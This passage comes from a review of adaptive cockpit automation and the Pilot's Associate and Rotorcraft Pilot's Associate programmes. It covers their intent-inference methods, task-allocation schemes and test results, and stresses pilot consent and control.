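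Consent also seems to help people remember who is doing what. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) had 17 students keep two reservoirs at the right level while watching gauges that a computer could take over. Students performed best overall when the computer started the automation and they ended it, but this depended on leaving the gauges automated for much of the time. They also made proportionally more mode errors, such as trying to reset a gauge that was already automated, when the computer started the change. The proportion of these errors fell in a second experiment, where the computer signalled that a change was due and the person made it.

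In *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*, Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) describe a system that leaves even more to the crew. Their Crew Workload Manager displays each pilot's workload as low, medium or high, with a five-minute history, and warns them when one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low. The pilots then decide whether to move a task from one to the other.

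Six men, one of them with a private pilot's licence, tried the display in an airliner simulator. Each shared five simple tasks with a researcher who posed as another participant, and the pair could pass only the radio task back and forth. Each man did two trials without the display and two with it, starting from a different split of the tasks each time.

| Average per 15-minute trial | Without the display | With the display |
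|---|---|---|
| Time with unbalanced workload, one starting split | 190 seconds | 125 seconds |
| Time with unbalanced workload, the opposite split | 212 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Correct offers or requests to move the radio task | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Incorrect offers or requests | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The reduction in unbalanced time was large, at about 1.5 standard deviations, and the increase in incorrect offers was not statistically significant. The display improved how the pair shared the work, but task performance did not change significantly. Everyone flew without the display first, so practice may account for part of the gain, although they had already trained for hours.

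A bigger limitation is that the display was always accurate, because its readings came from the script that set the difficulty of the tasks, not from sensors on the pilots. A real version would have the same false alarms as any other workload detector. They would do less harm than in an adaptive system, because a pilot can ignore a wrong reading, whereas an adaptive system would already have moved the task.

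The most recent of these systems is for combat aircraft. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a test environment from researchers at the defence company Thales, the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Participants fly a simulated Rafale, a French fighter, to attack ground targets, refuel in the air, and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace. In a preliminary study, they flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that recommended taking control and waited for them to accept or refuse.

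| Average | No assistance | Pilot switches on the autopilot | AI recommends taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The AI condition had the best results on every measure, but Paul and colleagues do not report significance tests or the number of participants. The averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, which might mean that four people flew each condition twice. If there were eight flights with three targets each, participants missed eight of 24 targets without assistance, three with the autopilot and two with the AI, so the autopilot and the AI differed by one target.

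The autopilot and the AI differed in what they could do as well as in who started the change. The autopilot could control height and heading, while the AI could also fly the aircraft to its next objective, so the AI may have helped more simply because it did more. Paul and colleagues also list the flights in a repeating order that always ends with the AI. If participants flew them in that order, they had the most practice when they used the AI.

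STAR-SKY also has an automatic mode, in which software takes control under preset criteria without waiting for the pilot. The pilot study did not include this mode, so its results are evidence about whether an AI's suggestions help a fighter pilot, not about whether the AI should act without consent. Testing whether it should would require comparing the same software with and without the need for pilot approval, including in some emergencies too brief for the pilot to respond.

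## Pilot's Associate and the inference of pilot intent

The systems compared so far move tasks in response to the pilot's performance, workload or instructions. A good weapon systems officer in the back seat also relies on knowing what the pilot is trying to do. The officer looks for the target on the radar if the pilot has decided to attack, or works out the fuel if the pilot has decided to go home. Pilot's Associate, a joint programme of DARPA and the US Air Force, tried to build software that could give this kind of help to the pilot of a single-seat fighter.

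### The origin of the associate

Miller and Dorneich trace the concept to 1978 work by John Reising, an Air Force engineering psychologist. DARPA took it up under its Strategic Computing programme, which paid for military applications of artificial intelligence. Work on Pilot's Associate began in February 1986. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas led parallel teams, each with an award of about $40 million. The Air Force wanted to find out whether AI could make its post-1995 fighters more effective and more likely to survive.

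The engineers chose the word "associate" to contrast with "drone", "assistant" and "coach". An associate would be competent across the whole job and share the pilot's goals. It would have some authority to start actions or interrupt the pilot, but would normally follow the pilot's lead.

The programme still had to divide tasks between the crew and the software. Strom (1985), in *Pilot's Associate*, proposed starting with everything they had to accomplish together, working out the decisions and actions this required, and only then assigning them to one or the other. This method was conventional function allocation, but the plan for the software to track the pilot's goals and adjust its help during the flight was new.

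### One threat, five programs

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five cooperating programs: two that assess the situation, two that plan, and one that interacts with the pilot. The table shows how these programs would handle a hypothetical threat, a missile battery discovered after takeoff.

| Program | Its job | What it does about the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Works out what is happening outside the aircraft | Identifies the battery's radar and estimates whether its missiles can reach the aircraft |
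| System status | Tracks the condition of the aircraft | Reports that the radar jammer is working at reduced power |
| Tactics planner | Responds to immediate threats | Proposes a turn away and a descent behind a ridge |
| Mission planner | Adjusts the plan for the whole flight | Finds another route to the target and checks fuel and arrival time |
| Pilot-vehicle interface | Connects the pilot with the other programs | Displays the proposed turn, then checks whether the pilot flies it |

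Each program depends on the others' results. If the jammer is weak, the aircraft must stay farther from the battery, and the longer detour uses fuel that the mission planner had reserved for the flight home. Carl Lizza, who managed the programme for the Air Force, and three colleagues describe a sixth program, an executive that coordinated the others, in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop. Without the executive, the tactics planner might keep turning the aircraft away from the battery while the mission planner kept turning it back.

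A British Tornado pilot came to the workshop sceptical but left seeing real value in the idea. The pilot's example was getting home low on fuel after a strike, a job mainly for the system-status program and the mission planner. It is also one of the easier jobs to automate, because calculating fuel and distance is simpler than predicting an enemy's next move.

### When the software could act without asking

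The programme's first interface principle was "The pilot is in charge." By default, the software proposed a plan and the pilot decided, much as at McDaniel's consent level. The designers had a practical reason, since the software would be useless if pilots switched it off. Miller and Dorneich recall that most associate programmes had to deal with mistrustful, risk-averse pilots and made design decisions to suit them.

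Another principle was that controlling the associate had to take less effort than it saved. This limits how often the software can ask for permission. If a pilot needs two seconds to read and approve a radio change that takes one second by hand, the associate adds a second of work.

The designers therefore gave pilots several ways to respond to a plan. A pilot could explicitly approve or reject it with little effort, or decide before the mission. The pilot could also ignore the plan, with predictable results, or show acceptance or rejection through actions. For example, a pilot who starts the proposed turn away from the missile battery has apparently accepted the plan. But the pilot might be turning for another reason, and the software would then wrongly treat the turn as consent.

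Before the mission, pilots used a planning aid called the Mission Support Tool to set whether they or the software would do various tasks at each stage. In flight, the associate could take over an authorised task when the pilot's workload rose. Lizza and colleagues admitted that the pilot might not know who was responsible for what at a given moment. They asked whether this confusion was tolerable and left the answer to later tests.

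Besides acting without consent in dire emergencies, the software might take over if the pilot was disabled. Lizza's group expected that a fully developed associate could not only level the wings but also keep the aircraft safely in the mission until the pilot recovered. They recognised that such software might not need a pilot at all, especially as the early demonstrations had required little pilot action. They answered that people and computers are better at different things, and that the sensors and software of the time would severely limit an aircraft flying without a pilot.

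### From an action to a goal

Intent inference means working out from a pilot's actions which goal or plan the pilot is pursuing. Pilot's Associate used it to choose which information to show the pilot and to tell whether the pilot had accepted a plan. The software mainly used logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities, an approach Miller and Dorneich credit to Norman Geddes's 1985 work.

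Geddes used scripts and plans to infer a pilot's intent. A script is a stored sequence of actions for a familiar job, such as preparing to land. A plan is a way of reaching a goal, and it can explain actions that do not follow a script. The programme later organised this knowledge in a plan-goal graph, a diagram with actions at the bottom and links leading up through alternating layers of plans and goals. In *Computer-aided fighter pilots*, Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990) call the graph the key to the system's design. The graph let the software make recommendations during air combat without questioning the pilot.

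Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a report for NASA, illustrate the graph with the landing gear. A pilot who raises the gear may be climbing after takeoff, abandoning a landing, preparing to land with the gear up, or cycling gear that has failed to lock. The inference works roughly like this:

1. The software detects that the pilot has raised the gear.
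2. It checks whether a plan already in progress explains the action. If the pilot is climbing after takeoff, the search can stop here.
3. Otherwise, it follows the links from the action to other possible plans and tests the rule on each link. For example, landing with the gear up makes sense only if no more than one of the three landing gears works after several attempts.
4. It continues upwards from the plan to a goal, and then to any larger plan that the goal serves, until it reaches something already in progress.
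5. It marks the new plan as active and removes any plan that cannot be true at the same time.
6. If nothing explains the action, it passes the problem to an error monitor.

The interface then selects information to suit the plan, such as a map of the airport and its radio frequencies for a normal landing.

An action the software can't explain may be a mistake, but McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, give two other explanations: the software may have misidentified what the pilot was doing, or the pilot may have started a second task alongside the first. The software can revise its estimate or wait for another action. It could also ask the pilot, but this only helps when the pilot has time to answer. The distinction between errors and changed intentions later became central to the design of German crew assistants.

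The rules also have to describe what the pilot is doing, which may differ from what the pilot ought to be doing. Rouse and Hammer use the example of a landing at low thrust. A pilot with healthy engines might be practising this, so the rule should check how much thrust the pilot is using rather than whether an engine is damaged. Abandoned plans are also hard to detect, because a pilot may just stop working on a plan without doing anything that contradicts it.

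### A hard turn with three explanations

Rules can leave several explanations for a pilot's action without showing which is most likely. McCoy and Boys suggested that the software could assign each explanation a probability. Suppose a fighter is approaching a waypoint with an enemy aircraft on its radar, and the pilot turns hard. The pilot might be evading a missile, attacking the enemy or navigating. For each goal, the software multiplies the goal's probability before the turn by the probability that a pilot with that goal would turn hard.

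| Goal | Probability before the turn | Probability of a hard turn given this goal | Product | Probability after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 35% |
| Attack | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 52% |
| Navigate | 60% | 5% | 0.03 | 13% |

The products add up to 0.23, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Navigation was the most likely goal before the turn but is now the least likely, because pilots rarely turn hard to reach a waypoint. Attack is now slightly more likely than not.

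The next action settles the matter. The pilot might release flares or lock the radar onto the enemy:

| Goal | After the turn | Probability of flares given this goal | If the pilot releases flares | Probability of a radar lock given this goal | If the pilot locks the radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | 35% | 60% | 88% | 5% | 4% |
| Attack | 52% | 5% | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Navigate | 13% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

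If the interface had switched to an attack display after the turn alone, it would have been wrong almost half the time. Waiting for another action makes the inference much more reliable, but may delay the switch by a second or two, which is too long for an evading pilot.

The situation can be as informative as a second action. If a missile warning before the turn had raised the probability of evasion to 70 per cent, with attack at 20 and navigation at 10, the hard turn alone would have raised it to 87 per cent. Accurate intent inference therefore depends on accurate situation assessment, and a false missile warning would distort both.

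The calculation treats the goals as mutually exclusive, but in combat a pilot can dodge one missile while preparing to fire another. It also treats the two actions as independent once the goal is known, although pilots often perform actions in a habitual order.

### Templates and probabilistic plan recognition

Template recognition compares the pilot's actions with stored sequences and picks the closest match. It is fast and easy to check, and works well for checklists but less well when the order of steps varies. Four steps can be done in 24 different orders, and mixing them with four steps of another job, again in any order, produces 40,320 sequences.

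Robert Goldman, Christopher Geib and Christopher Miller avoided storing all those sequences in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (1999) by modelling how a person carries out plans. In their model, a person has one or more goals and chooses a plan for each. The person repeatedly picks one of the steps that are ready to do, and completing it may make others ready. The software identifies the combinations of goals and plans that could have produced the actions it has detected, and calculates how probable each combination is.

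In this model, actions the pilot has not taken also count as evidence. Suppose two navigation steps are available, selecting a waypoint and setting an altitude. If the pilot also intends to attack, two more are available, locking the radar and arming a weapon. The software starts with a 50 per cent probability that the pilot intends to attack and assumes the pilot picks among the available steps at random.

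A pilot with both goals would do the two navigation steps first with a probability of 2/4 × 1/3, or one in six, whereas a pilot who was only navigating would certainly do them first. Those two steps therefore lower the probability of an intended attack from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent (one in seven), although neither step contradicts an attack.

The model can also account for steps the associate performs. If the associate arms the weapon, the pilot no longer needs to, so the pilot's failure to arm it stops counting as evidence against an intent to attack.

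However, someone has to supply the probabilities, and the number of possible explanations grows quickly as goals are added. Pilots also choose their actions deliberately rather than at random. A pilot who intends to attack may finish the navigation first, and the model would then wrongly lower its estimate of the probability that the pilot intends to attack.

### Learning intentions from data

Newer systems learn the connection between behaviour and intention from examples, so experts do not have to write every rule. *Deep Neural Network-Based Modeling of Multimodal Human–Computer Interaction in Aircraft Cockpits* describes a model that uses the eye movements and EEG of an operator viewing an aircraft's radar page. The model classified targets with up to 98 per cent accuracy and recognised the operator's intention with 98.5 per cent accuracy.

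These figures are impressive, but choosing something on a radar page is a much simpler intention than deciding to evade or attack, and would be near the bottom of a plan-goal graph. Even the same accuracy might not be enough in combat. If a pilot performed 20 actions a minute, software that was 98.5 per cent accurate would misinterpret 18 actions an hour.

Other recent work predicts the intentions of pilots in other aircraft from what can be detected outside those aircraft. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) compares several methods. A decision tree, which applies a fixed series of tests, was 93 per cent accurate, but its confidence was low even when it was right. The conventional Dempster–Shafer method of combining evidence was only 85 per cent accurate because it gave too much weight to early evidence. Cockpit software with the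 same fault would settle on "attack" after the hard turn and give too little weight to the flares.

A pilot's words can also help a system infer intent. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) deals with airspace that has no control tower, where pilots announce their intentions to one another by radio. An associate in a single-seat fighter could use the pilot's radio calls in a similar way, though a pilot in combat may say very little.

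RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) describes VIPR, a newer form of the original idea, which tracks the pilot's intent, predicts enemy manoeuvres and gives tactical advice. In early simulations, pilots survived longer with its help. This result is more useful than classification accuracy, but it does not show how much the intent tracking contributed, since the predictions of enemy manoeuvres might account for the whole benefit.

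### What the simulated missions showed

Pilot's Associate was never flight-tested. Its second demonstration covered a narrow part of a realistic mission, and its third covered a more complicated mission using deeper knowledge. Both ran about six times slower than real time, so a response that should have taken one second took six. The experts at the 1990 workshop thought an associate needed to respond in one or two seconds. The demonstrations missed that target, even though it is much easier to meet than the 30 updates a second that some aircraft electronics require.

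Miller and Dorneich report that each team had completed a full-mission simulation by 1991. DARPA (1997) dates a real-time demonstrator to 1989, which is probably too early. Lizza and colleagues wrote in 1990 that the real-time demonstration was still to come, and Rouse and Hammer had to use a recording for their study because the live system was too slow.

Lockheed's technical lead, David S. (2013), recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* that Air Force pilots praised the final demonstration, and DARPA mentions further tests with F-15 pilots in 1992. Neither account gives measurements. The pilots' praise matters because they could switch the system off, but it does not show that they won more fights or made fewer mistakes, or that the software inferred their intentions correctly.

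### Twenty-two problems in 37 minutes

Rouse and Hammer examined the interface's weaknesses more closely. They replayed a simulated mission in which four fighters escorted eight F-15Es in an attack on an enemy airbase. A retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours in military aircraft watched the displays and pointed out anything that seemed wrong. When the pilot disagreed with a display, the researchers tried to trace the fault back through the graph, from the information to the plan and then to the goal.

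They found 22 problems in 37 minutes. For example, the software could not represent the pilot's need to see parts of the route ahead or the positions of certain friendly aircraft. It switched to a side view for every missile evasion, whether the missile came from the ground or from high altitude. It also announced tasks it had taken over even when the pilot could already see the effects on the displays.

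Only one of the 22 problems was a wrong numerical setting, although the software contained more than 500 information requirements with five to ten settings each. The software mostly handled what the designers had planned for. The problems came from omissions, which are harder to fix because there is no existing rule to adjust. Rouse and Hammer also found that many decisions used too few inputs.

The study covered only one pilot and one mission. The pilot knew the system very well, and the researchers' company had helped to build the interface. A pilot new to the system might have found different problems, and probably more.

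It also did not establish how often the software correctly inferred the pilot's intentions. The associate's planners supplied some of the active plans, so a good plan from a planner could hide a bad inference. Running the interface without the planners would have been the best test, but the recording did not allow this. The researchers sometimes had difficulty telling the software's display choices from those of the person who flew the original mission.

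Banks and Lizza, as quoted by Miller and Dorneich, concluded that the need to support human decisions should drive the design of an associate. The missing displays illustrate this, because a planner could calculate an excellent route and still be of little use if the interface did not show the part the pilot needed for the next decision.

### Why no fighter got the whole system

Pilot's Associate was a demonstration programme, and a finished system for a fighter would have needed a further programme. In 1990 Lizza and colleagues expected it to lead to advanced development and a flight test within five to seven years, but only once they had measured its benefits. They had not yet run it on the kind of computer that a fighter could carry, as the early versions used specialised AI workstations. The team was rewriting the software in C++ and planned to move it to Ada, the US military's standard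 programming language. The AI specialists at the workshop warned that moving such programs to Ada might be harder than expected and produce inefficient code.

Certifying the software as safe would have been harder still. Rouse and Hammer concluded that no method could guarantee that an intelligent system was free of modelling errors. An air force can test a route planner separately and let the pilot reject its routes, but an error in intent inference can spread through the whole system because the inference affects the displays, the division of tasks and even how the software interprets the pilot's consent. These problems probably explain why the complete associate stayed in the simulator, although the US Army later flew a helicopter associate with its own intent estimator.

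Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) describes AlphaMosaic, battle-management software demonstrated on the F-15EX fighter, as a new attempt at the idea behind Pilot's Associate, which has since ended.

### Did parts of it reach the F-22?

DARPA wrote in 1997 that elements of Pilot's Associate were "now being inserted" into the F-22, the Air Force's new stealth fighter. Miller and Dorneich repeated the claim in 2006, citing a 2004 statement by the ISX Corporation. The claim is plausible because Lockheed led both a Pilot's Associate team and the F-22 programme. The fighter also combines data from several sensors into one picture for its single pilot, much as the associate's situation assessment did.

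But neither account names the parts. In the same report, DARPA was much more specific about another contribution to the F-22, the silicon carbide-reinforced aluminium heat sinks in the aircraft's electronic warfare system. The report was a collection of DARPA's successes, so the agency had reason to present the programme favourably. Both accounts describe the transfer as still under way, although they are seven years apart if the later one reflects the position in 2004.

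Some of the programme's ideas or code may well have reached the F-22. But the evidence does not show that the aircraft received the intent inference or the adaptive division of tasks, which distinguished an associate from ordinary displays and planning aids.

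## Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

Pilot's Associate ran only in a simulator, but the US Army flew a similar system in a helicopter. The Army's $80 million Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme set out to build an associate for a two-person attack and scout helicopter. Supporting two people is harder than supporting one, because the software has to keep track of crew members who may be doing different things, and a task that one pilot cannot manage could go either to the software or to the other pilot.

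Merkel (1987), in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, discussed a version for helicopters before the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme began. Miller and Dorneich date the contract to 1995, before McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing, but the programme almost certainly began in 1993. The U.S. Army's *Army Science and Technology Master Plan* (1996) gives its dates as 1993 to 1999, and the contract number contains "93". Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* describes the last year of work as the sixth.

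The Army wanted the system to cut mission losses by 30 to 60 per cent, increase the number of targets destroyed by 50 to 150 per cent, and shorten mission times by 20 to 30 per cent. The baseline for these goals was a helicopter that performed like the Comanche, an armed scout then in development.

### The equipment and the aiding system

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999), by Christopher Miller and Boeing's Matthew Hannen, divides the system into two parts. One is a package of advanced mission equipment, including sensors, radios and targeting systems. Much of it is highly automated, but each item does a single job without accounting for the crew's goals.

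The other part, the Cognitive Decision Aiding System, connects the equipment to the crew's goals. It combines data from many sources into one picture, assesses the battlefield and the helicopter's own condition, and suggests plans. Six planners cover routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. For example, the equipment includes a thermal camera, and the aiding system might recommend pointing it at a particular ridge because the crew has just come under fire from there.

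Lockheed Martin worked on the decision aiding as a subcontractor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to provide smarts for helicopter program* (1999). Lockheed had earlier led one of the two Pilot's Associate teams.

The Cockpit Information Manager is the part of the aiding system that deals directly with the crew. It relies on a task network, a model of every task the crew or the software can do in the aircraft and the different ways of doing each one. Before takeoff, the network is tailored to the mission. In flight, the pilots' actions and outside events mark tasks as active or complete. An intent estimator matches the pilots' actions to templates and revises the network if the crew seems to be following a different plan.

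Miller illustrates this with a scenario that lasts about two minutes. A crew on a reconnaissance mission unexpectedly meets an enemy, and the sensor data activate a task called "actions on contact". The crew manoeuvres to avoid detection, scans the area, sends a spot report describing what it has found, and then decides to attack.

The sensors cannot detect some threats, such as small-arms fire. The intent estimator provides a second way to activate the task. If the pilots start evading, swing the weapons round and use the radio, the software can infer that they are in contact with an enemy.

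### Choosing who sends the spot report

Whenever the set of active tasks changes, the Cockpit Information Manager works out a new arrangement of the cockpit:

1. It updates the list of active tasks and ranks them by importance.
2. For each task, it chooses among the approved ways of dividing the work between the two pilots and the automation.
3. It works out what information each person needs for those tasks and assigns it to the displays or to sound.
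4. It estimates each pilot's workload under this arrangement.
5. It scores the arrangement, taking off points for high workload, missing information, unexpected behaviour and unnecessary changes to the displays.
6. If there is time, it tries other arrangements, and when time runs out it uses the one with the best score.

Most of these recalculations change nothing that the crew can see.

The spot report is an example of the second step. The pilots may have authorised three ways of sending it: the copilot does it alone, the automation prepares it and the copilot approves it, or the automation sends it without approval. They can also set which they prefer. On Sheridan's scale, the version with approval is level 5, and the version without it is level 7 or higher, depending on what the software reports to the crew afterwards.

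Here is a simplified version of the scoring with invented numbers. The copilot can handle a load of 90. Writing the report adds 25 to the load, approving one adds 5, and leaving it to the automation adds nothing. The crew prefers to write its own reports, so the software adds a penalty of 10 for having the copilot approve the report and 20 for leaving it to the automation. Every point of load above 90 adds another 3 to the penalty. The software chooses the option with the lowest total penalty.

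| Load from the copilot's other tasks | Copilot alone | Automation with approval | Automation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0** | 10 | 20 |
| 80 | 45 | **10** | 20 |
| 95 | 90 | 40 | **35** |

The copilot writes the report when workload is low, just approves it when busy, and is not involved when overloaded. If the crew had not authorised that last level, in which the copilot is left out, the software would still have to ask for approval at a workload of 95.

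This design splits invocation authority between the crew and the software. The crew decides which changes are acceptable before the flight, when it has time to think, and the software decides when to make them during the flight. This addresses Rouse's objection that an overloaded pilot is too busy to ask for help, while limiting the software to changes the pilots have agreed to. But the pilots have to predict, on the ground, when they would want to write their own reports.

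The software estimates workload from the list of tasks rather than from sensors on the pilots. This avoids a problem with physiological triggers, where the relief that automation brings can be misread as an easier situation. However, an estimate based only on tasks would be the same for a fresh pilot and an exhausted one.

### Changing the displays

The Cockpit Information Manager also controls what appears on each pilot's three large screens. It can choose the pages, remove unneeded symbols, position pop-up windows, and move or zoom the map.

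In Miller's scenario, the map first covers a wide area and shows the route. When the enemy appears, the map zooms in and replaces the navigation symbols with the enemy's position and weapons range. Once the crew decides to attack, the copilot's flight page may change to a weapons page. The system then recommends a firing position and explains the choice in a window that scores the position on nine criteria. That window is large enough to hide the enemy on the map, so the software searches for a place to put it where it covers nothing important.

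The software mostly chooses among familiar pages and symbols. The designers rejected having it create a new layout for every situation because military pilots train on fixed display conventions and may have only seconds to react. The penalty for changing the displays also helps keep them familiar, since a slightly better arrangement helps little if the pilot has to search for the altitude.

### Letting pilots correct the software

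Intent inference is normally invisible. A pilot whose map suddenly zooms in may not know whether the software has detected a missile or misunderstood a turn. The helicopter therefore had a small display that earlier associates lacked, with four lighted buttons at the upper right of each pilot's instrument panel. They showed, in words, what the software had inferred about:

- the overall state of the mission
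- the pilot's most important task
- the copilot's most important task
- the associate's own most important task

If one of these was wrong, the pilot could press the button and choose another. A crew that meant to fly past an enemy could, in effect, tell the software to stop helping with an attack.

Correcting the inferred task is more efficient than correcting its effects one by one. If the software wrongly infers an attack, it may change the map, the symbols and a page on each pilot's screens. One button press corrects the inference that caused all these changes. The display also helps with the confusion that the managers of Pilot's Associate had worried about, since each pilot can see what task the software has inferred for the other.

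However, the display's four short labels cannot show why the software reached its conclusion, and they show only the most important task for each person. If the software took over a minor task, the display would not show it.

### Four crews in a simulator

Boeing tested the system at its simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. The eight pilots formed four crews, who trained together for two weeks. Each pilot averaged about 14 hours in the classroom and 11 in the simulator. Other people played the headquarters, the artillery and up to three accompanying helicopters, and the crews chose their own tactics.

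Every crew flew with the advanced equipment alone and with the aiding system added. In each condition, a crew flew seven short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes and two full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. Boeing varied which condition came first in the full missions, so practice should not have favoured either one. Giving both conditions the same sensors and radios was also a good choice, because better equipment could otherwise have explained any benefit.

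Pilots rated their workload on NASA-TLX, on which lower scores are better:

| Rating (out of 100) | Equipment alone | With the aiding system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 57 | 46 | Yes |
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 | Yes |
| Time pressure | 62.1 | 45.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 | Yes |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 | No |
| Own performance | 35.0 | 42.1 | No |

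Mental demand also fell significantly. The pilots' ratings of their own performance on this questionnaire did not improve. Miller suggests they may have expected more of themselves when they had more help. On a separate questionnaire, they rated themselves as more effective with the aiding system, by a little over half a point on a five-point scale.

Before the test, the designers had decided that a display behaviour would be satisfactory if pilots rated its usefulness at least 3.5 out of 5 on average. Three of the four behaviours met this standard. Pilots reported correcting the software between "seldom" and "now and then", and least often when it was choosing symbols. They also found the software very predictable. All eight pilots could have switched off any of the behaviours, but they left them all on throughout the full missions.

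Intent estimation worked for only one task, actions on contact. Pilots said it "frequently" activated the task when it should have, but it also sometimes did so when they meant to continue past the threat. They tolerated these false alarms, and they rated each of the four labels on the task-awareness display at 4.0 or higher out of 5. Miller thinks the display may have made the mistakes easier to tolerate. That is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because no crew flew the aiding system without the display.

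The drop in workload is large for such a realistic simulation, but it comes from only four crews. The statistical analysis treated the eight pilots as separate cases, although the two in each crew flew the same missions and affected each other's work. The paper also appeared before the analysis of the crews' measured performance was complete. Its results are therefore the pilots' opinions, which cannot show whether the Army was closer to its goals for losses, targets destroyed and mission time.

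### Why the simulation did not test reallocation

The simulation left out automatic task allocation, the most important part of the design for adaptive automation, because Boeing and its partners had run short of time and money. The software changed what the pilots saw, but it did not allocate tasks, such as sending the spot report, between the copilot and the automation during the mission.

The 11-point drop in workload is therefore evidence that the rest of the aiding system helped. The planners may have saved pilots from comparing routes, and the display manager may have saved them from changing pages. The test cannot separate these benefits because crews had both or neither. It also cannot show whether moving tasks during flight would have reduced workload further, or raised it by making the division of work harder to follow.

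The pilots' tolerance of false alarms may not carry over to task reallocation either. When the software wrongly inferred contact with an enemy, the crew got an unsuitable map or page, which was annoying but easy to notice. If task allocation had been working, the same mistake might also have led the automation to send an unwanted spot report. Headquarters could have acted on the report before the crew pressed a button to correct the software.

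Testing reallocation would have required giving every crew the same planners and displays and letting the software move tasks in only some of the missions. In the others, the tasks would have stayed in the best fixed arrangement the designers could find. Comparing the two sets of missions would have shown whether changing the division of work during a mission was better than keeping a good fixed one.

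### What the Apache flights tested

The system first flew on 2 October 1998, in a modified Apache Longbow. Boeing (1998) reported that the two-hour flight included hovering and flying forwards, sideways and backwards, at up to 155 knots. The flight was meant to check that the new cockpit worked in the helicopter. The crew could give the system spoken commands.

Boeing planned full demonstrations at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground for January and February 1999, but the public debut there came in late July. By then the prototype had flown for more than 90 hours, according to Boeing (1999), with about 50 more to come. The flights included simulated combat missions and tests of advanced night-vision sensors. In October, Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 sorties in two months of testing at Yuma, and more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August. If the total includes these flights, nearly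 half of the sorties were demonstrations.

The flights were still an advance on the slow early demonstrations of Pilot's Associate, because an associate could now work in a moving helicopter with real sensors and radios. The Army had also wanted to use the flights to show how closely the simulator matched reality.

It is less clear whether the software reallocated tasks in flight. Boeing said that pilots could control how much of the planning and management of the helicopter's systems was automatic, which is adaptable automation. Boeing also said that the associate could initiate "actions on contact" but that the pilot could accept or reject anything it suggested. Neither statement establishes that the software chose between the copilot and the automation as it was designed to.

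Task allocation was probably still inactive in the flight version, though the designers could have added it later. It is not on Miller's list of changes for that version, which covers improvements to the position of windows, the control of the map and the recognition of actions on contact, particularly during a planned attack. The first flight was also only about seven months after the simulation.

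Boeing's announcements give the hours and sorties flown but don't compare crews flying with and without the aiding system. Miller and Dorneich cite Robertson's 2000 paper, *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*, for the flight programme, but they cite the simulator study for their claim that associates have improved performance and reduced workload. The flights are therefore good evidence that the system could operate in a helicopter, but the simulator study remains the main evidence that it helped the crew.

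### Lessons from building associates

Miller and Dorneich later drew several lessons from this and other associate programmes. They present the lessons as personal opinions, but Miller had worked on such systems for 17 years and had first-hand experience of most of the programmes.

Their main lesson is to keep the pilot in charge, as Pilot's Associate had tried to do. They give three reasons. The practical reason is that pilots have to be won over. The moral reason is that a pilot who is responsible for what the aircraft does needs the final say over it. The legal reason is that the laws of war, as they understood them, require a person to authorise the use of force. Software that controls the information behind that decision can weaken the person's authority even if it never fires a weapon.

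They also accept that pilots cannot reduce their workload without giving up some direct control. The aim is to make this acceptable to pilots, and the Army's system let them authorise tasks before the flight, correct the task it had inferred and switch functions off. This position is more convincing than a promise of both full control and less work.

The interface typically took 5 per cent or less of the development effort. Miller and Dorneich thought it deserved more attention, because a fault anywhere in the system eventually reaches the pilot through the interface. Pilots' first ideas about working with an associate often changed after they had used one for even a short time, so asking them what they want is not enough.

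Another lesson is that teams need to test their components together from early on, because the planners depend on the sensors and the displays depend on both. Miller and Dorneich say it rarely worked to build each part separately and leave integration until the end, a tempting approach when Boeing had seven partner organisations spread from California to New Jersey. A shared task model helped, because it gave engineers and pilots a common vocabulary and made it cheaper to add new equipment or tactics.

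They had mixed feelings about treating the software as a character. Thinking of it as a single associate helped the engineers build a coherent system, but they warned that an animated face could lead users to expect abilities it did not have. They count Microsoft's infamous paper clip, Clippy, as the most widely deployed associate. They were also interested in associates that learn the habits of individual pilots, but few programmes had the money to try this, so its value was unproven.

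### From one helicopter to a team of aircraft

According to Ramon Lopez in Flight International, the Army planned in 2000 to install the associate in a batch of 218 rebuilt Apaches from 2007, and was considering it for the Comanche and a command version of the Black Hawk. Boeing also intended to use it in the ground station of an unmanned combat aircraft. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004. Writing in 2006, Miller and Dorneich list several follow-on research programmes but no operational helicopter with the complete system.

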